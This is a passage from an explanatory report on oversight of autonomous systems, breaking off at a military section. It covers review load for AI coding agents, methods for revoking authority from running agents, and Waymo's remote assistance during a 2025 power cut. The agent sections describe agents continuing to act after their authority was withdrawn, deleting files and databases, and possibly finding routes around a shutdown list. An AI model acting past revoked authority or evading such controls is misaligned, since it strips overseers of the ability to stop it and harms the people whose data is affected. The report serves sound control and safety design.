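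It is hard to tell whether human oversight is already shrinking. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still watching. But users interrupt for different reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came from users who wanted to do the next step themselves. Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better agents alone could explain both changes, but users may also have become less careful.

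Agents can reduce the load by asking for help at the right moment. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions use a reviewer's time well, because the reviewer doesn't have to watch the agent and can answer before the work starts. But as with the subagent that pauses to ask, this only works if the agent recognises that it is uncertain.

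Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how much review a system needs. Suppose an agent gets a fraction q of its outputs right, a reviewer catches and corrects a fraction c of the errors in whatever they check, and the company wants a fraction g to be right in the end. The share of outputs that the reviewer has to check is then at least

(g − q) / ((1 − q) × c)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of errors and the target is 80% accuracy. The reviewer has to check at least 85% of outputs. If the agent were right 75% of the time, checking 31% would be enough. With the weaker agent, the company could not reach a 90% target even if it reviewed every output. More reviewers of the same quality would not help, so it would need a better agent or better reviewers.

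The formula assumes that every error matters equally and that reviewers stay equally alert, but deleting a database is worse than misnaming a file, and tired reviewers catch fewer errors. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to focus their limited attention on actions that nobody can undo. If the 0.8% of actions that Anthropic classified as irreversible were typical of Claude Code too, then at ten actions per prompt a user would approve one action every 12 or 13 prompts. That is manageable if the software recognises these actions in advance. It could easily have missed the PocketOS deletion, which started as an attempt to fix a login problem. Azevedo also recommends correcting errors early in a chain of agents, since every later agent builds on them.

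Good review can hide how often an agent is wrong. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, 90% of the final results are correct. A manager who sees only the final results may conclude that the agent needs less review, and reducing review lets more errors through. Azevedo proposes keeping a separate record of how often the agent was right before review.

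Records also need to show what happened to each correction. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that completes an order after receiving notice that its approval no longer holds. A log may show that someone withdrew the approval without showing whether the agent received the notice or used the old approval anyway. The researchers took 398 pairs of runs in which one agent had met its obligations and the other had not. After they removed details such as whether a message had arrived, 82% of the pairs looked identical, so no human or AI reviewer could have told from those logs which agent had met its obligations.

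## Withdrawing authority from running agents

The purchasing agent that completed an order after its approval had ended acted without authority. Revoking a permission is harder than refusing it, because the agent may already have used it to start other work or passed it on.

Suppose an employee in Toronto asks an agent at 2:00 p.m. to clean up old files. By 2:10 the agent has started two subagents in Sydney and given each a credential derived from its own. It has also queued a job with an outside storage service to delete an archive folder at 3:00. At 2:15 the employee realises that the folder holds customer records and cancels the task.

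The company's software ends the agent's process, revokes its credential and sends the storage service a request to cancel the job. By 2:16 all three steps are confirmed. The storage service deletes the folder at 3:00 anyway, and the subagents in Sydney are still working.

### Why the work goes on

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare what such confirmations establish. Applied to this case, the comparison looks like this:

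| Confirmation | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The process has exited | One program on one machine has stopped | Subagents on other machines and queued jobs |
| The credential is revoked | Its issuer no longer accepts it | Credentials derived from it, services that remember an earlier approval, and jobs accepted before the revocation |
| The service has acknowledged the request to cancel | The request arrived | The job itself |

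The queued job survives the revocation because the storage service checked the credential when it accepted the job and doesn't check it again at 3:00. A published standard allows this outcome, shown in the third row. The Model Context Protocol, a set of rules by which agents call outside tools, has an extension for long-running jobs. The extension's specification, *Tasks*, requires a server to acknowledge a request to cancel but not to stop the work, so the job may still finish normally. Zhu and Wang consider this design necessary because remote work may already be impossible to reverse.

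Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that what revoking an agent's authority can still prevent depends on how far its work has progressed. Revocation can block the agent's next attempt to read a file. Only the receiving service can stop a request the agent has already submitted, and nobody can recall information that has already reached its recipient.

A revocation may reach the right server and still have no effect where the agent acts. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 16 cloud machines. Eight gateways, programs that check each tool call before allowing it, kept their own copies of a permission. Two receivers accepted revocations, and each passed them to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working.

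That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Of the 225 calls that followed, only the 112 sent to the four cut-off gateways took effect. The result was the same in all 60 repeats. When the link worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. About half the calls took effect because the test's layout sent about half of them to the cut-off gateways, so this share does not indicate how often such faults happen.

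In another test, an agent chose its own next steps after a revocation. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, all without effect. When the revocation didn't reach the gateways, the agent made 344 calls in the same number of runs, which led to 145 changes to files and databases. Besides blocking a call, a refusal therefore seems to prompt the agent to give up.

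Liu, Yu and Zhang conclude that a system should report a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the revocation and a separate check finds no further changes to the files and databases. The sender gets the same delivery receipts whether or not the last link works, so it can't tell the two cases apart, as in the proof of the CAP theorem.

Late notice can also cost money. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a company that has presented an agent as authorized remains bound under common law to outsiders who deal with the agent in good faith and haven't heard of the revocation. If a subagent orders more storage space at 2:20 from a supplier who doesn't know about the cancellation, the company may have to pay for the order.

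### Four ways to end a permission

How much an agent can do after its authority is revoked depends on how it learns of the revocation. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares four methods and calculates the maximum number of unauthorized actions each allows. Let v be the number of actions the agent takes per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and let d be the number of ticks a message takes to arrive.

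With immediate notice, the centre sends a message as soon as it revokes the permission. The agent keeps acting for the d ticks before the message arrives, so it can take at most v · d unauthorized actions.

With checking at use, the agent's software checks with the centre whether the permission still holds. In Parakhin's version, it does this every c ticks rather than before every action. In the worst case, the centre revokes the permission just after a check. The agent then keeps working for c ticks until the next check and another d ticks until it receives the result, which gives v · (c + d).

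With a lease, the agent's permission lapses after T ticks unless the centre renews it, so the centre revokes it by refusing the next renewal. If the centre decides to revoke just after sending a renewal, the agent can still take up to v · T actions before the lease ends. This bound assumes that the lease starts when the centre sends the renewal. If it starts when the renewal arrives, the bound is v · (T + d).

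With an action budget, the permission lapses after n actions, and the agent has to ask for a renewal. If the agent has taken k actions since the last renewal when the centre revokes the permission, it has n − k left, which can't exceed n. This bound doesn't depend on the agent's speed, although a faster agent uses up its budget sooner.

Parakhin's main example is an agent that updates sales records at 100 actions per tick:

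| Method | Largest number of unauthorized actions | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | v · d | Delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Checking at use | v · (c + d) | Check every 23 ticks, delay of 1 tick | 2,400 |
| Lease | v · T | Lease of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Action budget | n | Budget of 50 actions | 50 |

All four results come from a simulation in which the agent acts at a constant rate and loses its permission at the worst possible moment, so the counts match the formulas exactly. This match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence of how real systems behave. The ranking also depends on the settings. A budget of 6,000 actions would allow as many unauthorized actions as the lease, and checking at use would allow 2,800 if it had the same five-tick delay as immediate notice.

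Leases that work for people can fail for software because programs act much faster. During a 60-second lease, a person making one request a second can make 60 unauthorized requests, while a program making 10,000 a second can make 600,000. Parakhin advises against permissions limited only by time for any agent that takes more than about ten actions a second.

The choice matters less for slower agents. In a second simulation, ten agents of a bank each acted in about half of all ticks. On average, a budget of 60 actions allowed 32 unauthorized actions, a lease of 120 ticks allowed 30, and immediate notice allowed 15. A language-model subagent that needs five seconds per action is slow in this sense, though a script it starts may not be.

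The budget of 50 actions also slows the agent far more than Parakhin estimates. He puts the overhead at 2%, because the agent has to renew once every 50 actions. But an agent that takes 100 actions per tick uses up its budget in half a tick. If a renewal takes one tick, as he assumes, the agent spends two-thirds of its time waiting. If the request and the answer each take five ticks, the agent works for half a tick and then waits for ten, so it runs at about 5% of its full speed.

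The agent could avoid the wait by requesting its next budget early, but this weakens the centre's control. To work without pausing, the agent needs approvals that the centre sent at least five ticks before it uses them. So when the centre revokes permission, the approvals already sent cover at least the next five ticks, or 500 actions, the same number as with immediate notice. A budget can reduce this number below 500 only by making the agent wait, which is consistent with the CAL theorem.

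### What each method costs when the link breaks

Suppose a subagent in Sydney takes one action every five seconds, and its link to Toronto breaks for an hour just after it has renewed its permission. If nobody has revoked the permission, any time the subagent spends idle during the outage is wasted. If Toronto revoked the permission just as the link broke, everything the subagent does during the outage is unauthorized.

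| Method | Time working | Time idle | Unauthorized actions if Toronto has revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 60 minutes | None | 720 |
| Ten-minute lease | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 120 |
| Budget of 50 actions | About 4 minutes | About 56 minutes | 50 |
| Check before every action, stop if no answer comes | None | 60 minutes | 0 |

An agent that can't renew its permission has to stop, so tighter control reduces availability. Immediate notice of revocation gives no control during a network partition because the message can't reach the agent. Checking permission at the time of use also gives no control during a partition if the designer lets the agent continue when it gets no answer.

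During the hour, Toronto can tell when a lease has ended but not when a subagent will use the actions left in its budget. A lease ends ten minutes after its last renewal, even if Toronto hears nothing from Sydney, though a slow clock in Sydney would extend it. A budget needs no clock, but a subagent with ten actions left might take them a week later. Combining the two therefore makes sense, for example in a permission that lapses after ten minutes or 50 actions, whichever comes first.

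A second route for revocations also helps, as long as the site can still be reached by at least one route. Liu, Yu and Zhang simulated 1,000 gateways, some of which never got the direct notice. When the gateways received revocations by regularly reading a shared log, each let through about 50 unauthorized calls on average. Direct notices backed by an independent repair route reduced this to less than one, but used eight messages per gateway instead of six.

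### What an action budget misses

The bound of n limits the number of actions but not the harm each one does. Even a limit of one action would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, which took a single call. Parakhin acknowledges this limitation and adds that a compromised agent could use its last 50 actions to do as much damage as it can.

The result also depends on what counts as an action. Claude Code's deletion of 48,218 files would have used little of a budget that counted commands, but a budget of 50 file deletions, enforced by the storage system, would have stopped it within the first second.

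Parakhin's bound applies to each permission separately, so budgets add up across permissions and agents. Ten subagents that each hold three permissions, with a budget of 50 actions per permission, can take 1,500 actions after a revocation. Zhou and Zhang describe a smaller case, in which a user wants to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, and the user ends up with two items even though both agents stay within their limits.

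One remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves an item before buying it. The software has to check what is left and reserve the item in one indivisible step, or both agents might reserve the last item at the same moment. But this brings the delay back, because an agent that can't reach the record can't buy anything. The company could instead divide the budget in advance, giving each of two subagents 25 actions. This requires no messages while they work, but one may run out while the other has plenty left.

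Retries cause a similar problem. If an agent orders an item and gets no reply, the order may have gone through, and a second attempt may buy the item twice. Shops and banks have long dealt with this by giving each order a number, so that the receiving computer can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang warn that this is less reliable for AI agents, because after a timeout an agent may change its plan, split the order or try another supplier, and the new request no longer matches the old one. They recommend treating the item as possibly bought, and subtracting its price from the remaining budget, until someone finds out what happened to the first order.

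Limiting an agent's actions does not remove what it has already learned. A subagent that has read 50 customer records still has them in its context after it loses access to the database.

### Certifying that a task has stopped

The employee in Toronto cannot learn from any of the four methods whether the task has ended. Zhu and Wang propose a shutdown protocol that uses a certificate to show this. The protocol covers a single grant of authority, here the permission the employee gave at 2:00, and everything that depends on it.

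At 2:15 the company takes the first step by marking the permission as retired in its master record. From then on, nobody can issue a new credential under it, pass it on or extend it. The same step records a fixed list of every service the task could reach and every message already sent between services under the permission. The change takes effect only in the master record, so a service in Sydney that hasn't received the update may still accept a request from one of the subagents.

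Each service therefore puts up its own barrier as soon as it learns of the cut, then rejects every request that relies on the retired permission. It must issue a receipt for any request it accepted before the barrier went up. The services' clocks don't have to agree, because each service uses the order of events in its own log.

The barrier has to be at the last point where the service can still refuse the job. For the archive folder, that point is 3:00, when the storage service starts deleting. A barrier at the entrance to the queue wouldn't stop the job, which had already entered at 2:10.

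The third step accounts for messages in transit. Suppose the storage service sends a deletion order to a separate backup service and then reports that it has no work left. The backup service hasn't received the order yet, so it reports the same. Both reports are true, but the order is still in transit. The protocol gives each such message its own number and requires proof that the receiving service accepted it, rejected it or let it expire. If the service accepted the message, the protocol must also account for the resulting work. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

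A verifier then gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Stopped | Every service has a barrier, and all work and messages under the permission are accounted for |
| Not stopped | There is proof that some work or a message is still open, or that a service accepted a request after its barrier |
| Cannot tell | Evidence is missing or contradictory, and there is no proof of remaining work |

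A missing reply never counts as confirmation that the withdrawal worked, however long the wait. If the backup service hasn't answered by midnight, the result is still "cannot tell". "Stopped" means only that the retired permission can't cause any new effects at the listed services. Files deleted before the barrier stay deleted, and other people's tasks may still be running.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases, with local programs standing in for outside services. The most informative cases scheduled an action and then tried to stop it in different ways:

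| What the test did after scheduling the action | Cases | What happened to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | 2 | Went ahead |
| Made the cut but put up no barrier | 1 | Went ahead |
| Made the cut and put up the barrier | 2 | Rejected |

The barrier also held after a restart and against a program that had loaded the old permission before the cut. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified to test it.

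These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but the researchers didn't try it with any real storage, payment or email provider. Their proof that the verdict "stopped" is never wrong also rests on the demanding assumptions that the list of services includes every route by which the task could have an effect and that the services report truthfully. An agent that found a route missing from the list could keep acting after the company received its certificate.

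Many outside services may be unable to take part in the protocol. If a service offers no way to list its pending work or put up a barrier, nobody outside it can tell whether it still holds a job, so the verdict has to be "cannot tell". A permanent partition can have the same effect. Leases help because the protocol accepts an expired lease as proof if the clocks are reliable and the lease covers everything derived from it.

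The protocol doesn't make revocation faster. Between the cut and the barrier, a service keeps accepting requests, and the number it can accept is again the agent's request rate times the delay. If the storage service learned of the cut at 2:20, it could have put up its barrier 40 minutes before the deletion. But an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds would have finished before most services had put up their barriers.

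### Sparing work that someone else has authorized

Suppose a colleague in accounts has also authorized one of the Sydney subagents, through a different agent, to sort invoices. If the company's software stops everything that the cancelled agent started, the invoice sorting stops too, although nobody has withdrawn permission for it.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, set out a rule for such cases. They treat permissions as a network of arrows, each running from whoever grants a permission to the agent that receives it. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as an employee. When someone withdraws an arrow,

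agents to revoke = agents with a chain before − agents with a chain after

Suppose the shared subagent has started a helper. After the company withdraws the cancelled agent's authorization of the subagent, both the subagent and the helper keep their authority, because a chain of authorization still reaches them through the accounts agent. If the accounts agent had never authorized the subagent, both would lose their authority.

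Two simpler rules revoke either too many agents or too few. Revoking C and everything below it stops work that B has authorized. Revoking only the agents that the company manages misses D if D runs at another firm, and D might then go on deleting files.

Liu, Yu and Jiang ran workflows in LangGraph, a toolkit for systems of agents. In 320 cases they withdrew one of an agent's two permissions. VERA let the agent keep running every time, whereas revoking everything below the withdrawn permission stopped it every time. Both results follow directly from the rules, so they mainly show that the software applies those rules correctly. It is less certain how often agents are shared in practice. Of 47 workflows taken from public applications, 31 had at least one step that could follow from several others, but the workflow diagrams show only the order of the steps, not who authorized them.

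When several withdrawals happen at once, the software has to remove all the withdrawn arrows before it looks for surviving chains. Suppose A and B both withdraw their permission from C at the same moment, and the software handles each withdrawal separately. The first calculation still counts B's permission and the second still counts A's, so C keeps working with no permission. In random networks, handling withdrawals one by one missed at least one agent in about 21% of the groups tested.

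Delay makes this mistake easy because Toronto may withdraw one arrow and Sydney the other before the sites hear from each other. If each site recalculates from its full list whenever a new withdrawal arrives, the two will eventually agree, but until then each may wrongly let C keep its authority. VERA determines which agents should lose their authority but leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems.

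The rule also assumes that either permission is enough by itself. If the company requires two people to approve a deletion, withdrawing one approval should stop it, so the software needs a different calculation.

A subagent that keeps its authority may still have to drop some of its tasks. Zhu and Wang require each remaining task to switch explicitly to a permission that is still valid and covers the same operation. Otherwise the subagent could use the colleague's permission to justify finishing the cancelled job. It can keep sorting invoices, but it has to stop deleting files for the employee in Toronto unless the colleague's permission also covers deleting them.

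## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff for advice

A driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance, so taxi companies employ remote staff to help cars in confusing situations. A signal between a car and the staff normally takes a fraction of a second, but in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, some cars stood at intersections for minutes because the fleet sent more requests for help than the staff could answer.

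### Driving a car and advising it

A remote driver watches video from the car and steers, brakes and accelerates over a radio link, so every correction has to cross the link in time. A remote assistant only answers questions or makes suggestions, and software in the car does the driving. If a child runs into the road, the software brakes without contacting the assistant.

Most US companies limit their remote staff to advice. Aurora's driverless trucks don't allow remote driving, as Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. This is one of the letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey, who began investigating remote assistance in February 2026. Tesla is an exception because its staff may take control as a last resort, when the car is stationary or nearly so, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car off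 a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car starts each exchange with a remote assistant, since the assistants don't watch the cars and wait for trouble. The car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even if it could confidently continue alone. The request goes to a free assistant certified for that kind of question.

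The assistant sees different information depending on the request, which may be a yes-or-no question about the scene, a check on whether the cabin is clean, or a call for a path around an obstacle. Assistants at Zoox, another taxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's planned next move. Motional's cars send a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace.

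The car's software stays in control while the assistant considers the question, and Waymo says the software usually finds its own answer before the assistant's arrives. If the assistant's answer arrives first, the software decides whether to use it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the assistant then returns to the pool.

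### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies for the average and worst-case time from a car's request until a person begins to respond, and from the response until the car acts on it. Most of the companies that gave figures reported only how long a signal takes to travel one way. Waymo explicitly excluded the time needed to assign, review and answer a request. The table, based on the report *Remote Back Seat Operators* from Markey's office, therefore shows latency and gives little information about loop time.

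| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | None reported |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | None reported |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Did not answer | Did not answer |
| Tesla | Did not answer | Did not answer |

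All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo argues that distance matters much less than network quality, and points out that its US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that overseas latency is two-thirds higher. Distance explains some of the extra 100 ms, but at most about half, because light takes about 54 ms to travel 11,000 km of fibre, roughly the distance from San Francisco to Manila.

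Markey's office also warns that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues. At 30 mph, a car travels 4 metres in 300 ms, so a remote driver who sees the road that late steers based on where the car was and may overcorrect, like the truck that closes a gap using old measurements. The driver's command also takes time to reach the car, so even a 150 ms delay each way adds 300 ms in total, on top of the driver's reaction time.

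No research or federal standard sets a similar threshold for advice, according to Markey's office. A single number would be hard to defend because some advice goes out of date much faster than other advice. A suggested path around a parked truck may stay good for ten minutes, while "the gap in traffic is clear" may be wrong after a second. The acceptable delay also depends on whether the car is waiting in a parking bay or in the middle of an intersection.

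The companies say their software would ignore outdated or dangerous advice. This should work when the car can recognise the danger itself, as with the cyclist in Waymo's example. It works less well for whatever the car asked about, since the car may have asked because it couldn't judge that itself.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped, as Texas law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

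These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not mention latency. The board was still investigating the cause when it published the account in March. Markey's office says a slow connection may have given the assistant outdated information, but offers no evidence. A delay of 150 ms would hardly matter with a bus that stands still while children board.

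The car had acted correctly on its own until the advice led it to make a mistake. A stricter rule might have helped, such as requiring a second assistant to agree before a car drives past anything that might be a school bus. That rule would also mean more requests and keep the car standing in a traffic lane for longer.

The case bears on a dispute over whether remote assistants are drivers. Waymo told a Senate committee that an assistant's information is just one additional input to the car. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that assistants are drivers "in a very real sense". He replies to Waymo that an accelerator pedal has also been just one computer input among many for decades. In his view, an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving.

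Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published about two weeks later, says that assistants respond only to specific requests and that the car's software can use or reject their advice. Waymo also told Markey that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found that its programme followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance.

Waymo's assistants don't steer or brake, as the company says, so it can accept a delay that might be dangerous for a remote driver. But in Austin the assistant's answer determined whether the car would pass the bus, and Koopman's description fits that decision better than Waymo's. He thinks the label matters less than whether the car and the assistant are safe enough together.

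### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and waits for the answer.

The timeline combines Waymo's (2026) account in its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's taxi service, and the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

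| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope well |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance is sent out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
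| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives most of its reports about driverless cars |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, and the figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to count stops rather than cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases.

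The cause wasn't obvious at first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks, which would have made this a partition. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered whether the networks had failed, the cars had rejected all the assistants' suggestions, or Waymo had managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's own account points to the queue, because the surge in requests created a backlog and some cars stood at dark intersections until somebody answered.

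### How a queue turns milliseconds into minutes

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, according to its letter, and about 3,000 cars, or roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. The figure of 70 excludes off-duty staff, though some press accounts give it as the size of the whole staff. Waymo does not disclose the number of requests, so the following example is hypothetical.

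Suppose a company has 200 taxis in a city and five assistants on duty, who each need 15 seconds per request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day the cars send eight a minute, so a car seldom has to queue. With a latency of 150 ms each way, the loop time is

0.15 + 0 + 15 + 0.15 ≈ 15 seconds

Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The 200 cars now send 40 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can handle, and a queue builds up:

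| Time since the power failed | Cars stopped and waiting | Loop time for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 | 54 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 63 | 3.2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 86 | 4.3 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 98 | 4.9 minutes |

The queue stops growing at about 100 cars because a waiting car sends no new requests. Staff give 20 answers a minute to 200 cars, so each car gets one every ten minutes. It drives for five minutes and waits for five, so half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

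Removing all latency would shorten the five-minute wait by only 0.3 seconds. Adding seven assistants, or having the cars ask for advice a third as often, would cut it to seconds. The wait grows abruptly once requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, so a system can seem fast for years and then fail within ten minutes.

Delays in a real queue may be worse than in this example, which assumes that stopped cars don't block each other. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may also ask for help, and the assistants may have to free the cars in a particular order. Smith warns that poor handling of requests can make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

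The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. They spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

### Asking less often

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions its cars ask. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, so one message to the fleet replaces many separate answers. This sets a limit in advance and gives each car more authority when the centre is busiest.

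The risk of asking assistants for fewer confirmations depends on how often they stopped cars from crossing at the wrong moment. Markey asked all seven companies what share of remote sessions changed the car's plan, and Waymo declined to answer, calling the figure a trade secret. The 7,000 crossings don't settle the question either, because Waymo hasn't said how many involved an assistant.

Waymo could also have taken its cars off the road sooner. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault and called the event an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's staff said they had wanted riders to finish their trips and that the power company had underestimated how long repairs would take. They also apologised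 for poor communication with the city.

Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, whereas the wait in the hypothetical queue nearly reached its maximum within 20 minutes. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. People still have to make the decision, but the alert should let them make it earlier.

### When stopping is dangerous

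Every company that uses remote assistance needs a safe fallback for when no answer comes. The usual fallback is to pull over, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. Aurora's trucks are designed to leave the freeway safely if an assistant doesn't respond, and Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to park.

During the power cut, some cars waited in intersections instead. This may be because the fallback starts when a car loses its connection, but these cars were still connected and waiting in a queue. A time limit would cover both cases. For instance, a car could treat a request as lost after 30 seconds without an answer and look for a place to park, just as the software in Sydney stops waiting for Toronto after a set time.

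Smith doubts that pausing in a traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4, an industry category for vehicles that can bring themselves to safety without human help. Smith argues that Level 3 might be the better label if a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He wants the industry's standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

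A stopped driverless car can be a hazard even when it blocks nobody, because people nearby don't know whether it will move. SFMTA describes a crash scene where firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up close to an overturned vehicle. The crew couldn't quickly confirm that the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured.

A stopped driverless car can do more harm by moving again than by staying where it is. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet (California Assembly Transportation Committee, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Cruise lost its permit and later closed its taxi service.

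Remote assistance worked better after a collision in Santa Monica. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, then stopped in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries. The software had to brake immediately, but the car could stay where it was until a person who understood the scene decided to move it.

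Stopping in a lane is more dangerous on a freeway, where other cars approach fast. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country.

### Rules about waiting time

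California's newer rules limit loop time. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The DMV can also restrict the size of a company's fleet, which would reduce the number of requests its staff handle.

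A California law signed in September 2026 adds fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay would probably have qualified for a fine. The law also requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028. An early version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, required at least one remote worker for every three taxis, and another version required one for every five. Even one for every five would be more than eight times Waymo's worldwide ratio of remote workers to taxis in February 2026.

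The Public Utilities Commission has been slower to act on the power cut. Its proceeding on driverless taxis produced a proposed decision in September 2026, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), which covers matters such as permits and airports but has no section on the power cut.

Outsiders also can't easily check how long cars wait for help. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it has per assistant. The commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential and released the count for December 20 as an exception. The DMV's new rules require companies to report immobilized vehicles, but these include only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for an answer and then drives on doesn't count. Under that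 definition, more than 96% of the 1,593 stops during the power cut would have gone unreported.

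## Military mission command

Armies have spent about two centuries working out how to direct people who are out of reach, and many now use an approach called mission command. The commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to them. If the orders stop making sense while the commander is out of reach, subordinates have a duty to depart from them. A driverless taxi can usually pull over and wait if its remote staff don't answer, but an army unit that loses touch with headquarters often can't, because the enemy keeps moving and neighbouring units may be counting on it.

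### One order written in two ways

The core of such an order is the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) recommends keeping it to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) still treats the manual as current doctrine.

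Suppose a division sends a company of infantry to a bridge. The commander could write the order in either of these ways:

| Detailed instructions | Purpose, task and limits |
|---|---|
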